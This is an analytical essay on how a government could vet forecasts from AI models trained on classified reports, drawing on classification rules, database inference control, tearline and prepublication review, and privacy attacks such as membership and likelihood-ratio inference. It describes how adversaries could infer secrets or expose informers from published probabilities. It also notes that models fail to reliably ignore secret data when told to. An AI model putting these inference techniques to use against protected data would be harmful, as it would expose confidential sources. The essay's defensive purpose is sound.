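The executive order allows an official to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals separately, and if that connection meets the standard for classification. According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, a 2017 notice explains when a compilation needs an original classification decision. The notice is still on ISOO's list of current notices, whose latest entry is dated November 4, 2026.

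This rule fits a series of forecasts quite well. For example, the forecasts for the island and for the leader's departure together suggested that the island was at risk of being seized because of an illness, not an order. Even if an official had judged each forecast harmless by itself, the pair could qualify as a classified compilation.

The rule is harder to apply when the items come out months apart. The official reviewing the second forecast needs to know about the first, and by then the first is public. Readers also know things that aren't in the compilation, such as how often an illness would lead to a seizure. The rule can't apply to a single forecast, because the order defines a compilation as a collection of existing unclassified items.

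Software may soon take over some of this work. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported in October that the Pentagon would begin a small trial of an AI system developed by the Air Force within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now make. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that faster declassification could help adversaries piece together secrets from separately released facts.

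### The same problem in databases

Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago in databases that hold information at several levels of classification. The software checks each request against the user's clearance, but a user can combine permitted answers to infer information they aren't cleared to see. The US National Computer Security Center, then part of the National Security Agency, reviewed the problem in a 1996 report on inference and aggregation.

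Suppose any clerk at the ministry may look up the first two of these tables, while the third is secret:

| Table | Example entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and rooms | Reyes works in room 214 | Everyone |
| Rooms and projects | Room 214 is used by Project Heron | Everyone |
| Staff and projects | Reyes works on Project Heron | Cleared staff |

A clerk who reads the first two entries can work out the third, which is secret, even though the database has enforced every rule.

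Designers can look for such chains when they plan the database and raise the classification of one link in each. If the ministry makes the list of rooms and projects secret, the clerk can't complete the chain, but maintenance staff may need that list. Designers also have to find every other chain that connects Reyes to Heron, which might run through a catering order or a parking permit. Programs can search a database for chains, but they can't find the ones that depend on facts the clerk knows from elsewhere.

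Another remedy is to record what each user has seen and block any request that would complete a chain. People who need only one of the two tables can still read it. But two clerks can each read one table and share what they learned, and a clerk who is unexpectedly refused may guess why.

Some designers proposed cover stories, which are false entries that the database shows to users with low clearance, such as "Room 214 is used by payroll". The ministry's own staff may then act on the false entry, and the cover story fails if one of them walks past the room.

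Chains of this kind give a definite answer, whereas a forecast usually changes a probability. Suppose four people work in room 214 and three of them work on Heron. The clerk can then be only 75% sure that Reyes works on Heron. A rule that clerks must not learn who works on Heron doesn't specify whether 75% is too much, so someone has to choose a limit. The ministry has to decide how far the probability readers assign to the order may rise above 3%.

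In this literature, "aggregation" often means that a large collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. The agency may give out one employee's number but classify the whole book, because it shows how many people work there and in which departments. Limiting each caller to, say, ten numbers does little good if callers can try again the next day or ask friends to call. A limit on how many forecasts each user may request would have the same weakness.

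The ministry's task is harder than the database designer's in one respect. A program can at least trace the links between facts in a database because they are stored in tables, but a language model has no such tables, and users can ask it questions that nobody anticipated.

### Versions for wider release

Intelligence agencies often need to warn people who aren't cleared to see a full report, so they write a tearline, a portion of the report that gives its substance without identifying sources, methods or other operational details. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive known as ICD 209, sets the rules.

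The agency that produced the report decides what the tearline may contain. Another agency can request one and propose wording, but the originating agency must approve it. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request, and at most 24 hours if there is an immediate threat to the United States or its people. It must justify a refusal, which the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. The head of either agency can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

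A reviewer applying this test could easily approve the island forecast, because it doesn't include the naval officer's name or any reference to intercepted messages, and a tearline is meant to pass on the substance. To spot the risk, the reviewer would also have to ask whether anyone could have known enough to justify 50% without a source close to the neighbouring leadership. ICD 209 allows agencies to leave out anything that identifies a source, so it would support a refusal on those grounds, but it gives no procedure for working out when a judgement alone identifies one.

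The directive requires a tearline's facts and judgements to be consistent with those in the original, so an agency could not give its own officials a forecast of 50% and put 6% in the tearline.

ICD 209 also covers the secret information behind public terrorism alerts, which are perhaps the nearest existing equivalent to a published forecast based on secrets. Of the two grades, an Elevated Alert warns of a credible threat with only general information about its timing and target, and an Imminent Alert warns of a credible threat that is specific and impending. When the Department of Homeland Security is considering an alert based on an agency's information, it must tell that agency as soon as possible. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to approve the alert.

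An Imminent Alert could lead plotters to look for an informer, much as the island forecast could. The government accepts that risk because people who know about the threat may be able to protect themselves. The case for publishing a monthly forecast read mostly by analysts and traders would usually be weaker.

### Reviewing what insiders write

People who have had access to classified intelligence must submit some of their writing for review before they publish it. ODNI's *Prepublication Reviews* (ICD 711, 2024) covers books, speeches, social media posts and novels, but only when the writer produces them in a personal capacity. An agency's own forecast is official material, so this review doesn't apply to it.

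The test for what needs review is still worth borrowing. A writer must submit any material if a fully informed person with access to the intelligence might reasonably think the material contains that intelligence or is "derived from" it. Some readers took this to mean that writers had to submit everything, since nobody can know what a fully informed person would conclude. ODNI later explained in a memorandum that the standard is what an informed intelligence professional might reasonably believe.

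The phrase "derived from" covers a bare probability much more clearly than a search for names and places does. Suppose an analyst who has read about the order posts a 50% forecast for the island on a public forecasting site. A colleague who had read the same reports would see where the number probably came from, so the analyst should have submitted it. An analyst who reached 50% from commercial satellite pictures might also have to submit it, if a colleague could reasonably suspect that it came from the reports.

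The agency's reviewers then check the material for classified information, consulting other agencies if necessary. They should approve it, suggest changes or refuse, and record their reasons. If they refuse, the writer can appeal to a different official. Suggesting changes and refusing are both awkward when the material is a probability. Rewording can't remove the secret from "50%", and an analyst who relied on public pictures may infer from a refusal that the guess was close.

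Reviews can also take too long. Agencies aim to finish within 30 business days, or about six weeks, so an analyst who submitted the forecast in mid-February might get an answer just as the question closed at the end of March. ODNI does tell agencies to handle short, time-sensitive requests as quickly as they can.

### The rule for AI outputs

The US intelligence agencies have a public rule that directly addresses models trained on classified data. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) says that classified data can change or influence an AI system exposed to it. Its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions, so the directive covers forecasting models.

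The chief AI officer of each agency must decide whether a system could reasonably "reveal or recreate" the classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, all its outputs take the highest classification and the strictest handling restrictions of any of that data. Staff may mark a particular output differently if existing classification guidance justifies it. If it could not, staff classify its outputs as they would comparable material produced without AI.

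How this rule treats the 50% forecast depends on what "reveal" means. On a narrow reading, the officer would look for passages or facts that the model could reproduce. A forecasting model might pass such a test, as VaultGemma passed Google's test for recited text, even if secret reports had moved its forecast from 6% to 50%. On a broader reading, a model reveals classified data if readers can infer from its outputs what the data contains, and a useful forecasting model would often fail that test.

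If an agency trained a model on a million unclassified documents and a single Top Secret report, every answer would be Top Secret by default, including a forecast of next year's wheat harvest. The agency could then publish a forecast only if its classification guidance supported a lower marking. Most such guidance lists classified facts, such as the name of a base, and would need new entries to cover probabilities.

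The directive also doesn't specify what counts as comparable material. An analyst who wrote "50%" after reading the same secret reports as the model would probably have to classify the forecast, while one who had read only newspapers would not. The first analyst seems the right comparison for a model trained on those reports, but an official in a hurry to publish could argue for the second.

ODNI left the chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies to write guidelines for judging whether a system can reveal or recreate data. The directive also requires officials to consider classification by compilation, so they could assess a series of forecasts together. But the main test applies to the model as a whole. Two forecasts from the same model can carry very different risks, and an agency that tests only the model might miss the riskier one.

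It is unclear how much of ICD 505 will last. In June 2026 the White House's NSPM-11 cancelled an earlier memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". ICD 505 bases its risk management rules on NSM-25. But NSPM-11 doesn't mention ICD 505, and the section on classifying outputs doesn't rely on NSM-25, so one can reasonably argue that this section survives. The directive is on the official list in ODNI's *Policies*, under a notice that the intelligence agencies' policies are under review.

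The White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. Those deadlines had passed by the end of October. Any newer rule on model outputs could be in the annex, which the public can't read.

ICD 505 doesn't bind foreign governments, and it covers only part of the Pentagon. It exempts AI that a department supplies to its own intelligence branch, as long as nobody uses the AI for intelligence purposes or runs it on the intelligence agencies' networks. Some models trained under the Pentagon's March plan could therefore be exempt.

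Guidance for the whole US government covers less. A March notice from ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or not approved to hold it. The notice describes predictions as one kind of AI output, but its instructions concern inputs, and it doesn't explain how to classify a model trained on classified information or its forecasts.

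### How British research centres check models

Some civilian institutions already test trained models before release. Britain's trusted research environments let approved researchers study confidential data, such as hospital records, on secure computers. Researchers can't take the records away, and staff check their results before releasing them. In a table, staff might look for cells that describe only one or two patients. They can't check a trained model that way, because it may hold traces of patients' records in thousands of numbers that mean little to a reader.

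In 2022 a British research project called GRAIMatter recommended that researchers and staff plan for a model's release before training begins, because some kinds of model are inherently unsafe to release. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored records of old ones, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records. Some support vector machines, another common type of model, also store some of their training records to use in making predictions.

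SACRO-ML, a free software package, carries out many of the checks. One part wraps around ordinary training software and warns researchers about risky settings. For instance, a decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of questions. If the settings allow groups of fewer than five patients, the package warns the researcher, because a prediction for a very small group can reveal what happened to the people in it. The package also checks whether the researcher has changed the model or its settings since training.

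The other part attacks the finished model. The staff know which records the researcher used for training and which the researcher kept out, and they can use this knowledge to simulate an unusually well-informed attacker:

| Check | What it does | What would count against release |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case membership attack | Trains a program to tell the two sets of records apart from the model's outputs | The program does clearly better than guessing |
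| Likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) | Compares the model's outputs with those of imitation models trained with and without a record | Training records stand out |
| Attribute inference | Tries to fill in a missing detail of a patient's record | It succeeds more often for patients in the training data |
| Structural check | Examines the model's size and the groups it creates | Very small groups, groups whose members all had the same outcome, or too many adjustable numbers for the amount of data |

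The software produces a report, but people decide whether to release the model, and they have to judge how much attack success is too much. If a model fails, the researcher can retrain it with safer settings. The research environment can also keep the model on its own computers and let outsiders send it questions without being able to examine its internals.

A ministry could adopt much of this to protect the naval officer. Its security staff could leave some debriefings out of the training data, run the attacks, and refuse to release a model that responded differently to the debriefings it was trained on than to those left out. The tests would need adapting, because researchers designed most of them for models that sort records into categories. LiRA also needs many imitation models, which would be expensive if each were a fine-tuned language model.

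The British checks would not protect the order to seize the island, because they are designed mainly to detect differences in how a model handles records inside and outside its training data. A forecasting model could handle the debriefings it was trained on exactly like the ones that staff had kept back, pass all four checks and still publish a forecast of 50%.

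## How could an agency vet an AI forecast before release?

To catch a forecast like the ministry's 50%, an agency would have to check what readers could infer from it, and no agency appears to have published a way to do that. The procedure below combines existing practice, methods from research, and some proposals that nobody seems to have tried.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. List the secrets to protect and how strongly each adversary already suspects them | Agencies already list classified facts. Estimating adversaries' beliefs is a proposal |
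| 2. Get a public baseline from a comparison model and from forecasters without clearance | Tested in research, but not with secret reports |
| 3. Measure the gap between the baseline and the draft forecast in log-odds | Standard arithmetic. Using it to decide on release is a proposal |
| 4. Test the draft together with related and earlier forecasts | Existing practice for documents, under the rules on compilations. A proposal for forecasts |
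| 5. Give a separate team only public information and the drafts, and have it try to name the secret | Existing practice for some official statistics. A proposal for forecasts |
| 6. Release, coarsen, delay or withhold the forecast, or publish the comparison model's instead | Existing practice for documents, except the last option, which is a proposal |
| 7. Record how much all the releases have disclosed so far | Researchers do this for differential privacy. A proposal for forecasts |

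### Who must not learn what

The same forecast can reveal different secrets to different readers. Traders and most governments don't know whether the neighbouring government has ordered the seizure, and put the chance at 3%. The neighbouring government does know, so the ministry has to hide from it the fact that someone has told the ministry.

Suppose the neighbouring government thinks there is a 10% chance that the ministry has an informer close to its leadership. It also thinks that, after an order, the ministry would be 80% likely to publish a forecast near 50% if it had an informer and 2% likely if it didn't. Publishing such a forecast would then multiply the odds of an informer by 40, raising the neighbour's estimate from 10% to 82%.

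The neighbour could also set a trap by telling one suspected officer about a landing it does not intend to carry out, then watching the ministry's forecasts. Even a rise from 6% to 9% might be enough to convict the officer. The list should therefore include every source whose reports alone could change a published forecast.

Officials then need to set a limit for each secret, for example that publication may at most double an adversary's odds of guessing it. No formula gives the right limit, because it depends on how much harm an adversary could do and how useful the forecast is. It's better to set the limit before anyone has seen the draft, so that nobody is tempted to loosen it to get that forecast released.

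### Building a comparison model

A comparison model trained only on public evidence shows how well the ministry's own methods can forecast without the confidential data. The closest tested example is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which compares pairs of language models that were alike except that one of each pair had extra text, such as invented biographies, inserted into its training data. The extra text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and individual items appeared up to 256 times.

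Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to change the probabilities that one of the larger models gave to the text, but a test for word-for-word recitation detected a difference only at 16 copies. An agency that searched its model's output for recited passages could therefore miss an effect that comparing probabilities would reveal.

Rewording the reports before training probably wouldn't help. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of each biography, it could still supply personal details. At high levels of repetition it was better at doing so from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. Timing mattered too. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no memory that the tests could find, while text in the last quarter left the strongest. Fine-tuning puts the ministry's reports at the very end. (All of these tests were of remembered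 text and facts, not forecasts.)

The comparison model also has to be trained like the full model, but without the secret reports. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that different ways of removing data from a model measure different effects and can rank the same documents differently. If the ministry used the original commercial model for comparison, the gap would reflect both the secret reports and the full model's training in forecasting. It should instead fine-tune the comparison model on a similar amount of public text in the same format. If the ministry updates its forecasting model every month from the previous month's weights, the comparison model has to start from weights saved before the model was trained on any secret reports.

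Two easier substitutes are risky here. The ministry could tell the full model to ignore the confidential reports. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, such an instruction left a 52% gap between the model and one that lacked the information. The ministry could also make a copy of the full model forget the reports, much as *GUDA* (2026) does with groups of pictures in image generators. But forgetting is often incomplete. If the supposedly clean copy still gave 35% because of traces of the reports, officials would wrongly credit public evidence with most of the 50%.

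Gao and colleagues note that training clean models from scratch is expensive. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small public model, with seven billion weights, on 512 high-end processors for three days. A comparison model can use the same initial training as the full model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which usually takes much less computing. In *FlexOlmo*, each later round of training used a twentieth as much text as the initial training. The Pentagon may have something like a comparison model anyway, since it plans to test models trained on unclassified data first, according to The Decoder.

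### What outsiders believe

A comparison model may interpret public evidence much better than outsiders do, so the ministry needs forecasters without clearance to find out what outsiders think. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. The ministry could run a smaller version and add its own questions.

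However, asking forecasters a question also reveals the ministry's interest in the subject. If the ministry suddenly asks about one small island, they will wonder why. The ministry could include the question among a few hundred routine ones that it asks every month, or use prices from a market that already covers the subject. It could also ask a strong open model with access to the news, as long as the model runs on the ministry's own computers and its searches don't reveal the subject.

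### Measuring the gap

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, the gap between the draft forecast p and a baseline b is

gap = log₂[p/(1 − p)] − log₂[b/(1 − b)],

and each unit is one doubling of the odds. Log-odds are better than percentage points here because they treat a rise from 1% to 2% as about one doubling, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% is almost nothing.

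Outsiders put the chance of a seizure at 6% and the full model gives 50%, a gap of 4.0 doublings. The comparison model divides that gap into a part that public reasoning explains and a part that comes from the reports:

| | If the comparison model gives 9% | If it gives 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Part explained by public reasoning | 0.6 doublings | 3.7 doublings |
| Part due to the secret reports | 3.3 doublings | 0.3 doublings |
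| Belief in the order, from the comparison forecast | 6.5% | 48% |
| Belief in the order, from the full forecast | 54% | 54% |
| Rise in the odds on the order due to the reports | 17-fold | 1.3-fold |

At 9%, most of the gap comes from secret data, and the forecast far exceeds a limit of one doubling on the order. The ministry could publish a figure of at most about 14%. At 45%, the forecast is well within the limit, and someone with the same public pictures and a good model could have reached almost the same number.

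The neighbouring government may still take the 50% as proof of an informer. The ministry could reduce that risk by publishing the comparison model's forecast, along with its public sources and methods, so that anyone can reproduce it. The neighbour would then have good reason to check its camouflage before investigating its officers.

### When training runs disagree

Two models trained on identical data can give different forecasts, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the documents. Repeating a training run shows how much the results vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

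*PolyPythias* (2025) describes 50 training runs of small language models that mostly developed alike, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of such models differ most for infrequent words and content words. They also found that the predictions of larger models converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Neither paper measured forecasts, but a question about an obscure island is probably more like the infrequent words than the common ones.

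The ministry should therefore train several comparison models. Suppose five models give forecasts of 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 12%. Their average is about 9%, and the full model's 50% is ten standard deviations higher in log-odds, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap. If the five forecasts were instead centered on 45%, with the same spread in log-odds, they would range from about 38% to 53%. One of them would then be higher than the full model's, and the ministry couldn't tell whether the reports had any effect.

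### What the gap can't show

A small gap doesn't prove that a forecast is safe. One secret report may describe the order while another says that half the landing craft have broken engines. Their effects could cancel out, leaving the full model at 9%, the same as the comparison model, but a forecast about repairs at the naval shipyard would still reveal secret information. The gap also doesn't show whether an attacker could use LiRA to detect that a particular debriefing was in the training data, so the ministry would still need the checks that research centres run on individual records.

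A large gap may be a false alarm. The full model might have misread preparations for the spring exercise, or fine-tuning might have made it overconfident about everything. To help tell these explanations apart, the ministry could fine-tune a control model on secret reports about an unrelated region. If the control also jumps to 50%, the full model's forecast probably doesn't reflect anything its reports say about the island.

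The gap also doesn't identify the secret. The full model could have learned from an archive of old operations that fuel purchases at one port come before landings, and newspapers might have reported the latest purchases. Its forecast would then rise to 50% without any current report of an order. To test this, the ministry could train another model on the archive alone. If that model also gives 50%, the ministry needs to protect the link between fuel purchases and landings.

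### Forecasts that pass singly and fail together

Suppose the ministry has decided not to publish anything about the island itself, but still issues monthly forecasts of ferry cancellations, fuel exports, ship insurance costs, reservist call-ups and the length of the spring naval exercise. In an ordinary month, each of these has a 55% chance of coming out above the public baseline. After an order, all five would. If the forecasts vary independently in ordinary months, a reader's belief in the order depends on how many high ones the ministry has published:

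| High forecasts published | Rise in the odds on the order | Belief in the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3% |
| 1 | 1.8-fold | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3-fold | 9% |
| 3 | 6-fold | 16% |
| 5 | 20-fold | 38% |

Each of the five forecasts is within a limit of one doubling, but any two together exceed it. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve all five. If the agency had released four in January, releasing the fifth in February would be a problem, even though it is no more revealing than the others.

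The real total would be lower if the forecasts tended to move together for reasons unrelated to the confidential data. For example, winter storms raise both ferry cancellations and insurance costs, so a reader who has seen the forecast for one learns less from the forecast for the other. The ministry can estimate this effect from past months if it has enough of them.

### Asking people who don't know the secret

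Such calculations work only for secrets on the list and links someone has thought of. A separate team could find others by trying to work out what the ministry knows from the draft forecasts and public information.

Officials who have read the reports can't vet a forecast well. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An official who knows about the order may assume that everyone can see it coming and approve the 50% forecast. The official might also read the order into a harmless forecast about ferries and block its release.

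Statistical offices already use a similar method called intruder testing, in which people try to identify individuals in data before or after its release. For forecasts, the ministry could give its team 20 possible secrets and ask them to assign each a probability before and after seeing the drafts. A second team would do the same with the comparison model's forecasts. If the first team ends up giving the order a 40% probability and the second gives it 6%, the difference is a direct estimate of what the secret data added.

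The members would need clearance because the drafts may be classified, but they must not have read the reports. They also can't forget what they have worked out, so the ministry would soon run out of new members. An AI model that had never been trained on the secrets could take the test thousands of times without retaining anything from earlier attempts.

If a team can work out the secret from the forecast, the forecast is dangerous to release. Failure is weaker evidence that it is safe, because a foreign intelligence service may have better experts and months to work on the problem.

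### Choosing what to publish, and keeping count

If the whole set stays within the limits and the team learns nothing, the ministry can release the forecast. Otherwise, it can use a coarser scale, wait until public evidence has caught up, publish nothing, or give the comparison model's figure. For an unscheduled note to an ally, officials can make this choice case by case, because nobody expects the note.

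A monthly forecast is harder to vet. Switching to the comparison model only when the two models' forecasts differ widely could reveal as much as a refusal, so the ministry has to choose one model for the whole subject in advance. One way to choose is to fine-tune a copy of the ministry's model on invented reports that point to an order, then measure how far the forecast moves. If it moves beyond the limit, the ministry releases only the comparison model's forecasts on that subject.

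The last step is to keep a record of every release, including who received it, both models' forecasts and the secrets it bears on. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a similar practice, which they call lineage tracking, for artificial data made with differential privacy. The ministry should recalculate what a reader of everything released so far would believe, and do so again when the outcome of a forecast becomes known. It shouldn't just add up the gaps between the two models' forecasts, because readers learn little more from three forecasts of 50% based on the same report than from one.

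Such a record lists the subjects on which the ministry's private view differs most from the public one, so it would be very useful to anyone looking for the ministry's secrets. It would need at least as much protection as the reports.

### Separating models by clearance

Comparison models would be much cheaper if developers could switch off a model's access to the secret data. US agencies usually have models retrieve secrets instead of training on them, so the secrets never enter the model's weights. According to German, these systems often also erase the questions and answers when a session ends. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, sees a dilemma in how much to give a model. "Feed it enough, it knows too much", she says, but with too little it can't do its job.

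An agency that trains on confidential data could build a separate model for each level of access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) calls this robust, because the forbidden knowledge isn't in the model, but impractical if it means maintaining dozens of versions. AdapterSwap, described in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), is lighter because it keeps one shared model and adds a small set of weights for each access level.

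FlexOlmo contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them handle each piece of text. Each data owner trains a copy of the public expert on private data, alongside the original, which stays frozen. Training alongside the same frozen expert teaches the experts to work together even though they never share data. An operator can later remove an expert without retraining the rest, which also removes that expert's data from the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed.

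A ministry with such a model could ask each question twice, with and without the secret expert, and get its comparison forecast with little extra work. It should probably skip the optional last stage, which adjusts the router using public text resembling the private data, since that could leave traces of the private data. The model also has to be built this way from the start. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026), which applies a similar idea to image generators, gives exact results only for models built from separate parts.

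Training experts separately may reduce accuracy. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together, using about twice the computing power. The loss might be larger for intelligence forecasts. If one expert is trained on the report about leave and another on the report about fuel, neither learns from both, and nobody has tested whether the combined model could still predict a landing.

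Model experts trained on private data can also leak their training text. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest. The researchers extracted 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert included, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy.

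El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, put both levels of access into one set of weights. A secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights, and only the rearranged model has the private knowledge. In one test, the rearranged model learned all 400 facts about invented people, while the public arrangement answered none correctly. Training the two together needs only about 5% more computing, but the largest model had 650 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Private training also changes weights that the public arrangement uses. El Feghali and colleagues limited the effect on the public arrangement, but a private fact that it can't state might still shift its forecast by a few points.

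In any design, the switch shouldn't depend on the model's own judgement. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several access rules at once. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes turning private experts on only when a separate system confirms the user's authorisation. Nothing the user types can override that system, and the experts stay off if the authorisation is missing or garbled.

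### Publishing only from models without secrets

The simplest policy, which avoids most of this work, is for the ministry to keep the full model for its own officials and publish only forecasts from a model that was never trained on secret reports. That second model mustn't be given secret reports in its prompt either. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified work doesn't train on its users' data, but that safeguard isn't enough here because a forecast could still draw on secret reports in the prompt.

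Publishing a forecast based only on public evidence loses the accuracy that the secrets would have added, and the loss depends on how far that forecast is from the full one. If the true chance of a seizure is 50%, publishing 9% instead raises the expected logarithmic penalty from 1 bit to 1.8, a serious loss for anyone living on the island. Publishing 45% raises it by less than 0.01 bits. The policy therefore loses almost no accuracy when public evidence explains the forecast, and loses the most when the full forecast would reveal the most.

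An agency would find it difficult to measure how much accuracy its forecasts lose on average when it protects secrets. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared 99 forecasts from US intelligence reports with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence community and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019) disputed this conclusion. The study didn't test how much secret information improves forecasts, but the dispute suggests that even a hundred questions may not be enough to show which of two sources forecasts better.

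This policy looks like the best default for routine monthly forecasts. Any extra accuracy the public gains from secret data reveals at least as much information about that data, and the ministry's own officials lose nothing under the policy. The ministry's choice of questions could still reveal something.

### When disclosure is worth it

Sometimes a government should reveal the secret so that people can protect themselves, as it may with an Imminent Alert about terrorism. The case for doing so is stronger if the informer is already out of danger, or if the operation will soon be obvious to everyone.

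Disclosure might also deter an attack, or at least prepare others for it. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said publicly that he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade Ukraine. The statement didn't prevent the invasion, which began six days later, but allied governments and the public had heard the conclusion in advance.

In such a case the ministry should issue a warning in plain words. A bare forecast of 50% could expose the informer almost as badly as the warning, and the islanders wouldn't learn from it when to leave or which harbour to avoid.
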